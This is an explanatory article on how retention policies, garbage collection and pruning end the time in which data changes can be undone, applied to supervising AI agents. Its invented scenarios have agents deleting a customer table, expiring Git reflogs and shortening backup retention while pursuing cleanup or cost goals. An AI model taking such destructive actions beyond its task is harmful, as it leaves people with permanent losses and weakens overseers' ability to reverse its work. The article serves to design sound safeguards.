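# How the ability to undo is lost: retention policies, garbage collection, pruning and the oversight of AI agents

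## What has to be true for an action to be undone

Computer systems that store data usually also keep *restore points*, saved earlier states of the data that people can use to reverse a mistake. The same systems routinely delete restore points. A *retention policy* sets how long they are kept, or how many. *Garbage collection* destroys data that nothing in the system still refers to, and *pruning* removes old restore points from a backup store, together with the stored data that only they used. If one of these processes removes the last good restore point before anyone notices the mistake, the mistake is permanent. Administrators have dealt with this risk for decades, but it has become more pressing with *AI agents*, AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools, running commands and changing data. Supervisors often let an agent work unattended, reasoning that they can reverse whatever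 it does.

In an invented example, a company sells subscriptions and keeps a database table of customers who have cancelled. On a Friday at 16:00, an agent told to free disk space deletes the table and a folder of scanned cancellation letters that its rows point to. On Monday, the billing program treats the missing table as an empty one and charges everybody, including former customers. On Wednesday at 10:00, a support worker reading complaints discovers that the deletion caused the charges. The *detection delay*, the time between a harmful action and someone noticing it, is 114 hours.

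The company can undo the deletion only if all of the following hold:

1. A restore point from before the action exists in the first place.
2. It covers everything the action touched.
3. It has not expired by Wednesday.
4. The action did not destroy it as well.
5. The company can load it and read it.
6. The restore finishes soon enough to be of use.
7. The company can offset the effects outside its own systems.

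### Which copies can bring the table back

A *backup* is a separate copy of data kept for loading back into the system after a loss. According to the dictionary of SNIA, a storage industry trade association, the copy is useful for recovery only if the data was in a consistent state during the copying. A program that copies a database file while changes are half written can produce a file of the right size that no database will open.

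A *snapshot* records the state of a disk, database or file system at one moment. SNIA defines it as "a point in time copy of a defined collection of data". Snapshots are quick to restore, but they are often stored on the same storage as the live data, and in that case a disk failure destroys both.

A *log* is a running record of changes. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) explains that a system can rebuild its state from an old state plus the log. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) gives the steps for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. The operator loads a full copy from before the disaster, applies the logged changes to it in order, and stops just before the harmful command. The operator needs both the copy and the log, because the logged changes must be applied to a full copy, and the copy alone restores only the state at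 the moment it was made.

*Soft delete* means marking data as deleted while keeping it recoverable for a fixed period. Common periods are 15, 30, 45 or 60 days, according to *Data Integrity*, a chapter from Google's guidance on running large services. Soft delete protects only against deletions made through it, and a plain table deletion in PostgreSQL bypasses it. The most devastating sudden deletions at Google came from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing code well. An agent with direct access to a database poses much the same risk.

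A *replica* is a second live copy, which by SNIA's definition applications can use without restoring it first. It stays current by applying every change made on the primary server, including deletions, so it is not the better kind of backup that many people take it for. PostgreSQL's manual page *Hot Standby* states that once the primary has deleted a table, the standby server "must not fail to apply" the deletion. If someone is reading the table on the standby, the server waits briefly and then cancels the reader's query so that the deletion can go through. A replica protects against the loss of a machine, but it doesn't help the company in the example, whose replicas lost the table within moments.

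The delayed replica is an exception because it applies each change only after a fixed wait. GitLab, which runs a large site for hosting software projects, kept a replica eight hours behind. When a user deleted a label, which also deleted its links to issues and proposed code changes, engineers paused the replica, let it catch up to just before the deletion, and copied the lost data back. The work took 90 minutes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers delayed replicas for the same purpose, to complement backups. But the method works only if someone notices the loss within the delay, and in the invented case an eight-hour delay ran out at midnight on Friday.

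An *archive* fails for a different reason. Google says people can load a backup back into an application, but not an archive. Archives serve audits, legal discovery and compliance, where a week's wait for a file may be acceptable. *Achieving Digital Permanence* (Blum and Beyer, 2018) distinguishes them by purpose instead: backups protect operations against failures, and archives preserve the record against change. If the company files a printed list of cancellations every quarter, that list could settle a dispute with a former customer. A clerk could retype it, but the company could not load it back into the application to restore the table.

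### From Friday to Wednesday

If the company backs up its database every night at 02:00, it has a restore point from 14 hours before the deletion. That backup contains the table but not the scanned letters, which are kept in separate file storage that is copied every Sunday. Letters that arrived between Sunday and Friday are in neither copy, so some of the restored rows will point to missing files. Google describes this problem in applications that back up several data stores independently. During a recovery, engineers have to work out how restored data in one store relates to live data in another.

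Whether Friday's copy still exists depends on the retention policy. If the company keeps seven nightly copies, it lasts until 02:00 the following Friday. If the company keeps five, the job that ran at 02:00 on Wednesday deleted it, eight hours before the support worker looked. The five remaining copies are intact, but none contains the table. The *undo window* is the time after an action during which a usable restore point from before it still exists. With five copies, that window was 106 hours, and the detection delay was 114. Detection can take much longer. In 19 of its own data recoveries, Google found that the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

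The job that deleted Friday's copy did what its owners wanted, since every copy takes up storage that someone pays for. Keeping old data can also slow a system down. Gray pointed out that early computer systems, like the accountants before them, never altered old records, since on tape it was easier to write a new master file than to change the old one. Disks made it possible to overwrite only the part that had changed, and most systems did so for performance, losing the old value with each change. Long histories can slow a restore too. In an example from Google, a full backup from three years ago with daily additions since then is a chain of over 1,000 interdependent backups to process one after another. Finally, when users delete their data, a service has to destroy it within a reasonable time to protect their privacy, so it can't keep backups of that data forever.

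Besides retention limits, a backup can be lost through *shared fate*, where one event or one permission can destroy both the data and its backup. For example, an agent clearing disk space may well remove the large backup file stored next to the database. Version histories can have the same weakness, though less visibly, because some discard an item's earlier versions when someone deletes the item. For this reason, version histories at Google have helped to repair corrupted data but have mostly not helped after accidental deletion. Blum and Beyer advise spreading copies over separate failure domains, so that no foreseeable disaster reaches all of them.

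A copy that survives may still be useless. Google recommends settling in advance whether the backup is complete or empty, whether there are enough machines to run the restore, and whether the restore depends on something outside the company's control, such as an offsite vault that is not open around the clock. Google found all of these failures in its own tests. Blum and Beyer add expired access permissions, instructions that new staff do not know, and storage media that no current machine can read.

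If the company restores the whole database from Friday's copy, it recovers the cancellations but loses the five days of orders placed since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reproduced this problem with small text files. They made an edit through an agent's file tool, added a later change in a different paragraph, and then restored the saved original, which erased the later change in all four versions of the test file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the edited and current text, removed the edit and kept the later change in all four. When both changes were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. GitLab's engineers avoided the problem by extracting only the deleted label and its links from the old state. The same approach is sensible for the company, though someone will have to reconcile Friday's list with any cancellations customers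 have sent in since.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a more ambitious undo system for an e-mail server. It recorded each user's request as well as its result. An operator could rewind the whole server, repair the fault and replay the requests on the repaired system without losing mail that had arrived in the meantime. But replay could contradict what users had already seen. If the repair changed the spam filter, a message that someone had read on Monday might vanish.

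Restoring a backup cannot reverse Monday's charges. Gray called operations that cannot be undone "real" actions, and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. Such an operation can sometimes be offset by a *compensating action*, a new action that counters the earlier one, which here would be a refund to every former customer. The remedy is partial, since a refund on Thursday does not cancel the overdraft fee that a customer's bank charged on Tuesday. Some effects cannot be offset at all. If the agent had published the table instead of deleting it, people who had read the names would still know them after a backup was restored.

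### How much loss, and how long a wait

Administrators set targets for two of these conditions. The *recovery point objective* limits how much recent data a restore may lose. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its contingency planning guide as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given the most recent backup. A company that backs up nightly can lose up to 24 hours of changes. The company in the example loses 14 hours of changes, or almost nothing if it also has an unbroken log up to Friday afternoon.

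The *recovery time objective* limits how long the restore may take. NIST defines it as the longest a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on everything that depends on it becomes unacceptable. It should normally be shorter than the outage the business can tolerate, because staff need time after the restore to process the work that has piled up. For customers of its Dedicated hosting service, GitLab aims to restore service within eight hours and lose no more than four hours of changes. A restore can go only as fast as the data can be copied and the logged changes applied. In 2019, GitLab needed roughly five hours to fetch a full copy of about two terabytes from storage, and engineers might then have had to apply up to 24 hours' worth of logged changes.

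Neither objective sets how far back a restore can reach. Both start from an outage that people notice at once, and a deleted table causes no outage. A company that copies its database every hour over the previous copy has a recovery point objective of one hour but cannot restore the table on Wednesday. Spending more does not necessarily help. Shorter recovery times cost more, and NIST's example of a backup method for the most critical systems is mirrored systems and disk replication. A mirror is the fastest way to restore service after a fire, but on its own it would have copied the agent's deletion immediately.

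### Agents that act without asking

People who design rules for supervising agents commonly give an agent more freedom when its actions can be reversed. Under the policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest, an agent may take a restorable action and report it afterwards, but may never take an irreversible one on its own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. This is reasonable, since approving every step is slow and a mistake that someone can reverse usually does little harm. But it also means that if the undo fails, nobody has checked the action at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it found, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

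*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action and requiring human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. It claims that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible, but this is true only while the snapshot exists. Waghmare and Sufi are more careful. They require that the earlier state be fully recorded, that whoever undoes the action have the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and that no outsider have seen or acted on the change. Anyone who relies on a saved copy must also declare how long it will last, although their experiments did not test what happens when it expires. A supervisor could have checked the table deletion against these requirements at 16:00 on Friday and approved it, because the staff could still load a backup from that morning. Because only the last five nightly copies were kept,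 the deletion became irreversible at 02:00 on Wednesday without any further action by the agent.

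## Retention periods: how the time left to undo runs out

The company in the example lost its last good copy eight hours before anyone looked for it. It could have foreseen this risk, because its settings for how often it makes copies and how long it keeps them determine how long a clean copy is certain to exist.

### The guaranteed window

Suppose a company makes a copy every I days and keeps each one for W days. When a harmful action happens, the latest clean copy is between 0 and I days old, so it will last for another W − I to W days. The worst case is an action just before the next copy, which leaves an undo window of only W − I. Staff can therefore count on finding a clean copy only if

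D + R ≤ W − I

where D is the detection delay and R is the response time, meaning the time from noticing the harm to securing the copy. In the example, W was five days and I was one, so the guaranteed window was 96 hours. The company actually had 106, because the agent deleted the table 14 hours after the last copy and not 24.

If D + R falls between W − I and W, whether a clean copy remains depends on when the action occurred between two copies. If it was equally likely to occur at any point in that interval, the chance that a clean copy remains is (W − D − R) / I. With a delay of 114 hours and an immediate response, the company had a one in four chance of still having a clean copy.

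The response can be quick if staff can place a *hold*, an instruction that prevents a restore point from being deleted until someone lifts the hold. *Retention policies*, in the manual for the PostgreSQL backup program Barman, describes a "keep" command that exempts a full backup from the retention policy indefinitely. Without a hold, R must include the whole restore. Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe* gives an example from BigQuery, a service for storing and analysing large amounts of data. BigQuery keeps deleted data for seven days after the normal period ends, and customers cannot extend this. They must ask support staff for access and finish copying the table within the seven days. For a table of several terabytes, the copy job may time out and need several retries.

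Some services combine several schedules to lengthen the window cheaply. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the application hosting company Railway, lists daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for one month and monthly copies kept for three. Railway's *Backups* gives the exact periods as 6, 27 and 89 days. Subtracting the interval between copies, with a month counted as 30 days, gives guaranteed windows of 5, 20 and 59 days.

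| Schedule | Kept for | Guaranteed window | Most that is lost from before the harm | Most that is lost if the whole database goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day | 6 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days | 7 days | 27 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 days | 30 days | 89 days |

The later someone notices the harm, the more data a restore loses. On day 4, a clean daily copy is certain to exist. By day 12, every daily copy dates from after the harm, so staff have to use a weekly or monthly one. By day 40, only a monthly copy is old enough. Restoring the whole database then could erase 70 days of changes, 40 from after the harm and up to 30 from before it. If staff extract only the damaged table, they keep the other data but can still lose 30 days of good changes to that table.

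Saved logs avoid most of this loss because staff can replay changes up to the moment before the harmful command. Railway offers this too. It keeps the last four weekly full backups and describes its recovery window as roughly four weeks, but the guaranteed window is 21 days, because the oldest backup is only three weeks old just after a new one finishes. Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's managed database service, avoids a similar shortfall by storing backups for up to a week longer than the period the customer has chosen, since replaying the log to the earliest moment in that period requires a full backup from before it. Barman likewise keeps the most recent backup from before the chosen window.

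The inequality limits how long people who supervise agents can wait between reviews. If someone checks an agent's changes every Monday, a mistake can go unnoticed for seven days, but the daily copies are guaranteed to cover only the last five.

### Copies of damaged data

Every backup made after data is damaged contains the damage, so a customer can have many backups without a clean one. A Railway customer who uses all three schedules (daily, weekly and monthly) has about 13 copies at any time. If faulty software corrupts a table on day 0, the corruption is in every daily copy by day 6, every weekly copy by day 27 and every monthly copy by day 89. The customer still has about 13 copies then, and all the backup jobs have succeeded.

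Slow deletion is harder to repair. Google gives the example of a fault that deletes ten rows a minute for weeks, or 14,400 rows a day. No single copy can restore all the data, because one from before the fault began lacks the rows that users have added since, and a later one lacks the rows already deleted. Staff have to collect rows from several copies, and when a copy expires, the rows that only it contained are permanently lost. If the company has only six daily copies and notices the fault after three weeks, it has lost more than 200,000 rows and can recover only those deleted in the past few days.

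A clean copy also becomes less useful with age. Google points out that bad data spreads as other records copy references to missing items and later transactions build on them. Developers change the software and data format in the meantime, so an old backup may no longer work with the current version. Staff may also need to restore different parts of the data to different points in time.

### How long people take to notice

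The inequality is only as reliable as the estimate of D, and there is little evidence to base one on. In Google's study of 19 data recoveries, the hardest cases were discovered weeks or months late, and the most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. Google also reports that people or monitoring systems find most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days, and concludes that there may be little reason to soft-delete data for longer.

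This is weak support for a 60-day limit, and weaker still for the common soft-delete periods of 15 and 30 days, because a majority can leave almost half of the cases outside the period. The figure also includes hijacked accounts, whose owners probably notice sooner than the owners of a slowly decaying database, and it leaves out damage that nobody has found. Google published the figure in 2016 about its own services, which have far more monitoring than most companies can afford. A small company would do better to treat 60 days as a minimum.

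In a 2012 incident at Google, noticing a mistaken deletion and restoring tracks from tape took more than a month. A redesigned program for removing deleted tracks from Google Music first ran on 6 February. On 6 March, a user reported that the player was skipping tracks. Two days later, engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. Backup tapes held 436,223 of the tracks, and Google had made these available again by 13 March, 36 days after the first run. If Google had kept the tapes for only 30 days, it could have noticed the problem in time and still lost copies before finishing the restore.

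The other 161,000 or so tracks were lost before Google backed them up, so no retention period would have helped. Most were purchased or promotional tracks, which Google replaced from the store's originals. It had users' devices upload the rest again.

Shortening D is an alternative to keeping copies for longer. Gmail runs daily checks on its stored data, and its developers expect to find out within 24 hours if a bug has made the data inconsistent. But these checks find only the kinds of fault that someone has thought to test for. If an agent deletes the wrong customers and everything linked to them, the database is still consistent, so a consistency check won't detect the mistake.

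### What services keep by default

A team that never sets a retention period gets the vendor's default, which for databases is often a week or less. The figures below come from the vendors' documentation, including AWS's *Backup retention period* for managed databases, Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* for a data warehouse (a database built for analysis), Microsoft's guide to its SharePoint file service, and Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. Warehouse vendors use "time travel" to mean querying or restoring earlier states of a table.

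| Service | Default | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| AWS RDS | 7 days through the web console, 1 day through a program or the command line | 0 to 35 days; 0 turns automatic backups off |
| Microsoft Azure SQL Database | 7 days | 1 to 35 days for most databases; optional long-term copies for up to 10 years |
| Snowflake time travel | 1 day | Up to 90 days on the more expensive editions |
| Google Cloud BigQuery time travel | 7 days | 2 to 7 days, then 7 more through support |
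| Microsoft SharePoint | 93 days in the recycle bins | Backups for 14 more days, through support |
| Google Drive | 30 days in the trash | 25 more days, through an administrator |

The one-day default at AWS matters most for agents, because they usually create databases through a program or the command line. A person who creates a database in the web console gets a week by default. If an agent sets up a database on Thursday and deletes half of its contents on Friday evening, the time to undo the deletion runs out on Saturday evening, before anyone is back at work.

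The office suites' longer periods depend on how the deletion happens. In SharePoint, a file deleted in the browser goes to the recycle bin, but a program can either recycle an item or delete it outright. Outright deletion skips both recycle bins and leaves only the 14 days of backups. These backups restore a whole site or subsite, so recovering one file may undo a lot of other people's work. Even a recycled file may not last 93 days, because SharePoint purges the oldest items when the second bin is full. In Drive, emptying the trash ends the 30 days early. An administrator then has 25 days to restore the data, but must restore everything the user removed in a chosen range of dates.

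### Deleting by age or by number

Some retention policies delete copies at a certain age, and others keep the last N. The two can give the same result while backups run on schedule, but they differ when backups stop. If a company deletes copies after six days and its backup job fails unnoticed, the store is empty six days after the last successful backup. Under a rule that keeps the last six copies, all six remain because no new ones arrive to replace them. They grow older, but an old copy is much better than the empty backup store that GitLab's engineers found in 2017. *Retention rules*, from the manual of the backup vendor Acronis, warns that a rule can delete a customer's only backup and leave nothing to restore from if the next backup fails.

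When a policy keeps a fixed number of backups, making them more often shortens the period they cover. Suppose the policy is to keep the last five, and an agent makes a backup before each risky command. After five such commands in one afternoon, every backup from before that afternoon is gone. If the agent made its mistake that morning, no clean copy remains.

People who make backups irregularly still have good reason to keep a set number of them rather than delete them by age. In *How do I do keep a specific number of restore points*, a question on the forum of the backup vendor Veeam, Rubin described a team that backs up a server only before installing updates. The team wants to keep the last five versions, whether the oldest is two weeks or six months old. Version 13 of Veeam's software no longer offers this for backup jobs, and Veeam's chief product officer confirmed in reply that automatic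 retention for these jobs is now based only on age. The officer added that the software should still keep the last few restore points, probably three, so that not every backup is deleted if a job stops running.

Deleting backups by age is safer if the software always keeps a minimum number of copies, but customers cannot assume that theirs does. Barman offers such a minimum but sets it to zero by default, although its window-based rule always keeps at least one backup. Veeam's *Retention Policy for Outdated Backups* describes an optional setting in another Veeam product that deletes a machine's entire backup if no new restore point, job session or log copy has appeared for a chosen number of days. This removes the backups of machines that a company has retired, but also those of machines whose backup jobs no longer start.

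Deleting a database can also put a time limit on backups that were previously limited only by number. Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* explains that customers of this managed database service choose how many automated backups to keep. After a customer deletes a database, the service removes the retained backups one per day, so with a setting of seven, the last is removed seven days after the deletion. In *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention*, xingl724 asked Google's user forum for help two days after the last backup was due to be removed. A respondent said that no official documentation promised a grace period, and advised the user to contact support and look for any manually exported copies.

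A minimum number of copies protects against an empty store, but not against a store full of damaged copies. If the damage came before the backups stopped, all three remaining copies may contain it.

### Rules applied to the wrong data

Changing a setting can shorten the retention period for data people already hold. In August 2020, the accounting firm KPMG lost the personal chat histories of 145,000 users of Microsoft Teams, a workplace messaging program. An administrator who meant to remove one person from a retention policy probably applied the policy to the whole firm instead, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (2020). MSPoweruser, a technology news site, dates the change to Saturday, 15 August, and reports that Microsoft could not recover the chats. Channel conversations and shared files survived. The University of Oxford's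 *Teams Cautionary Tale* used the case to warn staff never to keep essential business data in personal chats.

Teams stores a record of each personal message in the user's mailbox. A background program deletes records that have passed the retention limit, and Teams then removes the matching messages from its own database and from users' devices. Office 365 for IT Pros explains that a separate backup of the mailboxes would have been only a partial remedy. KPMG could have restored the records for legal searches, but Microsoft offered no way to load them into Teams as chats, so the backup would in effect have been an archive.

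Snowflake's settings carry a similar risk. If an administrator shortens a table's retention period from ten days to one, the change also applies to existing history, so customers lose access to days 2 to 10. A change to the account's period applies to every table without its own setting. Administrators can guard against this by setting a minimum period for the account, which overrides any shorter one. In BigQuery, deleted tables keep the period that was in force when they were deleted. In Snowflake, later changes to the period of the database or schema do not affect tables that have already been deleted.

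An agent should not be free to change retention settings. Microsoft's advice on reducing backup costs for Azure SQL Database includes cutting the retention period to the minimum the customer needs. An agent told to lower a storage bill might do that, and so shorten the time left to undo its own earlier actions. Lengthening the period again would not restore backups the service had already deleted.

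UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a live system because of an expiry date nobody knew about. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that in early 2023, Google's operators used an internal tool to set up one of the fund's private clouds, a reserved group of servers that ran many of its systems. They left one field blank, and the tool applied a default, unknown at the time, of a one-year term followed by automatic deletion. When the year was up, the system deleted the private cloud. Google notifies customers before carrying out deletions they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no warning.

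The fund had duplicates, but one deletion removed both. Accounts differ on where they were. In a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) said they were in two geographies. Google Cloud's later account, which UniSuper's page now links to as a clarification, describes a private cloud spread over two zones of a single region.

The backups survived because they were stored outside the private cloud, so the one-year term did not apply to them. UniSuper credited backups held with another provider, while Google credited copies in its own storage service in the same region and third-party backup software. Staff used the backups to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that members could not use the fund's online services for nine days. Google has since retired the tool, checked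 all other private clouds of this type for the same problem and corrected the deletion behaviour. Reviewing the backup retention policy would not have prevented the deletion or the outage, because the fault was in a setting of the live system that the customer had never seen.

### How privacy law limits the window

Keeping every copy for years would satisfy the inequality, but data protection law often rules it out. Under the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. In many circumstances, people can also have their data erased without undue delay. The regulation sets no retention period for backups, so each organisation has to choose one it can justify. The duty to erase limited Google's engineers in the Google Music incident. They switched off the faulty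 deletion program but were under pressure to turn it back on, because other users had asked for their tracks to be deleted.

Suppose an organisation promises to destroy data within E days of a user's request. If it first soft-deletes the data for S days, the data stays in the live database during that time, and new backups may still include it. The last of those backups can be made at the end of the S days and then lasts for another W, so the organisation can keep its promise only if S + W ≤ E. The inequality for the undo window then becomes:

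D + R ≤ E − S − I

If a service promises to erase deleted data within 90 days, uses a 30-day soft delete and makes weekly backups, the guaranteed window for undoing a mistake from those backups is at most 53 days, a little less than the 60 days within which Google finds the majority of its problems. Railway's monthly copies would break the promise, because after a 30-day soft delete they could still contain the data on day 119. Soft delete helps undo deletions made through it, but it leaves less time to undo every other kind of mistake.

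One reason organisations delete data early is that deleted data can't be stolen. The University of British Columbia's notice *A 90 Day Data Retention Schedule for MS Teams Chat* cites data breach risk and storage use as reasons for removing personal chats after 90 days. University of Waterloo's *Teams Chat Retention Policy* (2025) introduced the same limit to manage information risk. If a Waterloo user accidentally relies on a chat as the only record of a decision, they have 90 days to notice before the chat is deleted.

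Privacy duties also complicate restoring a backup. Loading one from two months ago brings back the records of everyone who has asked for erasure since. Staff then have to delete those records again, using a log of the requests. If the log has a shorter retention period than the backup, staff may be unable to tell which records to remove.

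## Garbage collection: how old versions are found and destroyed

Garbage collection deletes data that nothing refers to any more, rather than going by the age or number of restore points. Many mistakes remove such a reference, such as when someone deletes a branch of a software project, overwrites a database row or replaces one release of a program with another. The old data needed to undo the mistake usually stays on disk for a while, but the collector will destroy it because nothing refers to it.

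### How a collector chooses what to delete

Most collectors follow the same four steps:

1. They start from the *roots*, the names that count as in use, such as the branches of a project or the current version of a table.
2. They follow every reference from the roots and mark all the data they reach.
3. They spare unmarked data that is still within a *grace period*.
4. They delete the rest.

A garbage collector accounts only for the references it scans, so writing an old version's identifier in a support ticket does not protect that version from deletion.

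The main purpose of a grace period is to protect work in progress, not to let users undo deletions. GitHub's *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022) describes how garbage collection can damage such work in Git, a program that software developers use to store versions of their code. The problem starts when the collector finds that nothing refers to an object, C. Before the collector deletes C, a user creates a branch that points to it. The server now lists C among the objects it has, so another user uploads work that builds on C without sending C again. The collector then deletes C, which damages the new work. To make this unlikely, Git keeps recently written objects even if nothing refers to them.

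The grace period starts when a program last wrote the object, which may be long before the object lost its last reference. If someone removes the last reference to a three-week-old object today, a two-week grace period may already be over.

### A lost commit in Git, day by day

A *commit* is a saved version of a project, with a pointer to the version before it, and a branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work. Git also keeps a *reflog*, a list of the commits that each branch has pointed to. The collector treats reflog entries as roots, so it keeps a commit that someone has removed from a branch as long as the reflog lists it.

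According to Git's manual page for version 2.55 (June 2026), reflog entries last 90 days by default, but only 30 if the commit is no longer part of the branch's current history. The shorter period applies to the commits that someone would need to undo a mistake. It is shorter, according to the manual, because most users want to clear out such leftovers sooner. After the entry expires, only the grace period remains, which is two weeks by default. Git's draft release notes for version 2.56, from September 2026, list no change to these periods.

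Suppose an agent commits work at 10:00 on 1 September. At 11:00 it runs a hard reset, which moves the branch back to an earlier commit and discards everything since. Full garbage collections run on 25 September, 5 October and 12 October.

| Date | What happens | How to get the commit back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The reset removes the commit from the branch | Look it up in the reflog |
| 25 September | A collection keeps the commit, because the reflog lists it, and writes it to a new file | Look it up in the reflog |
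| 1 October | The reflog entries reach 30 days | Look it up in the reflog, until the next collection |
| 5 October | A collection removes the entries but spares the commit, which Git last wrote ten days earlier | Search all unreferenced objects |
| 9 October | The grace period ends | Search all unreferenced objects, until the next collection |
| 12 October | A collection deletes the commit | Find another copy of the project |

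Searching the unreferenced objects is much harder than reading the reflog, because the results do not show which branch a commit came from. Wizard Zines' *lost commits*, an illustrated guide, rates the reflog as "annoying" and the search as a "nightmare". Without the collection on 25 September, even a search would have failed, because Git would have last written the commit on 1 September and the collection on 5 October would have removed it along with the reflog entries. A full collection can delete a lost commit once 30 days have passed since the reset and 14 days since Git last wrote the commit.

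Git starts maintenance in the background after many ordinary commands. Under the old default, this maintenance did nothing unless the project had more than about 6,700 loose objects or 50 packs (files that bundle many objects), so a lost commit in a small project could survive for years. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) describes a new default that merges packs gradually and runs a full collection only when it would otherwise merge everything into one pack. Steinhardt (2026) points out in *builtin/maintenance*, the proposal for this change, that Git may now expire reflog entries even when the stored objects need no cleanup. According to Git's documentation, 100 expired entries are enough to trigger this.

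Objects tend to last longer than before, because gradual merging does not check whether they are reachable. But in a busy project, entries in the list that makes recovery easy may disappear sooner. An agent that commits after every small edit can add 100 entries in a day, so Git may remove them soon after they expire.

A *stash*, a set of unfinished changes that a user puts aside for later, has less protection than a commit. If the user drops it, no reflog entry remains, so only the rest of the grace period protects the changes.

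Files that someone has added to Git but not yet committed are in a similar position. In *How to recover lost files added to Git but not committed* (The Universe of Discourse, 2016), the programmer Mark Dominus describes finishing a project, adding all the files, and then running a hard reset, perhaps believing that they were already committed. The reset deleted the working files and the list of added ones, but Git still had the contents because adding a file stores a copy. If Dominus had not added the files, he would have had to start over.

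According to Git's online book, users can almost always recover committed work but probably can't recover lost work they never committed. This is a serious limit for agents, which may create and delete many files between commits. If an agent deletes files that nobody has added to Git, Git has no copy of them. The reflog also belongs to one copy of the project and isn't included when the project is cloned, so if an agent works in a temporary clone that the system discards after the task, the reflog is lost too.

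An agent can also remove this protection, because Git accepts "now" as the value for all of these periods. Expiring every reflog entry and then pruning, both with the value "now", destroys all abandoned commits at once. Developers do this to remove a leaked password, but an agent told to free disk space might do it too.

### How GitHub changed its collector

GitHub normally keeps unreachable objects and removes them only occasionally, usually because a customer has uploaded a password or key by mistake. These removals used to cause problems, especially in busy projects. Git determined the age of an unreachable object from the date on its file, so every recent one needed its own file, and a project with millions of them could slow down every other project on the same server. Putting them all in one pack did not help, because they then shared a single date. Rewriting any one of them restarted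 the grace period for all, so almost nothing ever expired.

GitHub's engineers solved this with *cruft packs*, which store unreachable objects together but record a separate date for each. The collector also keeps an old object if a more recent unreachable one refers to it, so if a version comes back into use, none of its objects are missing. Git now uses cruft packs by default.

Cruft packs do not prevent the accident with object C, so GitHub also made deletion reversible. During a collection, GitHub moves expired objects into a separate "limbo" repository. If a program then finds objects missing from the main repository, GitHub copies them back from limbo. Git's collection command has an option that writes pruned objects to another directory, so other organisations can build something similar.

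The check looks only for objects that the repository still needs. It would not bring back the agent's commit from 1 September, because the repository is complete without it. A person could find the commit in limbo, but only if they knew to look there before GitHub emptied it.

GitHub's figures show how much storage and memory it takes to keep everything. Garbage collection shrank one project from 186 gigabytes to 2. It reduced GitHub's own main codebase from about 57 gigabytes to 27, and from nearly 60 million objects to 11.8 million, which saves around 7 gigabytes of memory in each maintenance run.

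### Old rows and old tables

Many databases also keep old data for a while after a change. When a user updates a row in PostgreSQL, the database writes a new version and leaves the old one in place until a cleanup process called vacuum removes it. The roots here are the running transactions (groups of reads and writes that succeed or fail together), and vacuum may remove an old version as soon as none of them can still read it. PostgreSQL has no ordinary command for reading old versions, so they are of little use for undoing a change even while they exist.

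CockroachDB, a database that spreads its data over many servers, keeps old row versions for a set period, a few hours by default. Users can query the data as it stood at any moment in that period. An operator who notices a bad update in time can read the old values and write them back without loading a backup. After the period ends, the garbage collector may remove the old versions at any time.

Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg are formats that store very large tables as many separate files. A change writes new data files and a new list of the files in the current version. Users can "time travel" to an earlier version as long as its list and files still exist, but Delta Lake has different retention periods for the lists and the files.

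Delta Lake's cleanup command, VACUUM, by default deletes data files that no version of the table has used in the last seven days, according to Microsoft. The log that lists the versions lasts 30 days, as Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum* explains. Suppose an agent deletes half the rows of a table on 1 September and VACUUM runs on 10 September. A supervisor who opens the table's history on 12 September will still find the version from 31 August, but restoring it will fail because the files with the deleted rows are gone.

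Running a query on the old version is a better check, but it can mislead as well. Databricks warns that a cluster of servers may still have copies of the deleted files in its disk cache, in which case the query succeeds until someone restarts the cluster. A supervisor should test on a freshly started cluster. VACUUM also has a preview mode, DRY RUN, which lists the files it would delete.

Old versions probably don't survive as long as they used to. An older manual page, Delta Lake's *Table Utility Commands*, states that nothing triggers VACUUM automatically, so old versions remained until someone ran the command. Databricks now recommends letting its service run VACUUM automatically, to save storage and ensure that deleted records are removed. After this change, a team used to going back several months may find that it can go back only a week.

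In Apache Iceberg, each write creates a snapshot, a record of the files that make up the table at that moment. When a cleanup job expires a snapshot, Iceberg removes it from the table's metadata and deletes the data files that no remaining snapshot needs. Palantir's *Iceberg table retention* confirms that an expired snapshot also disappears from the table's history. This history is therefore a better guide than Delta Lake's to what users can restore, but it doesn't show that older restore points ever existed.

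Keeping a fixed number of snapshots carries the same risk as keeping a fixed number of backups, but the risk is greater because every write creates a snapshot. In an example from Cloudera's *Expire snapshots feature*, 24 snapshots cover a day on a table that changes once an hour, but a table that changes every minute needs 1,440. An agent that saves its results row by row can therefore quickly create enough snapshots that the one from before it started is deleted.

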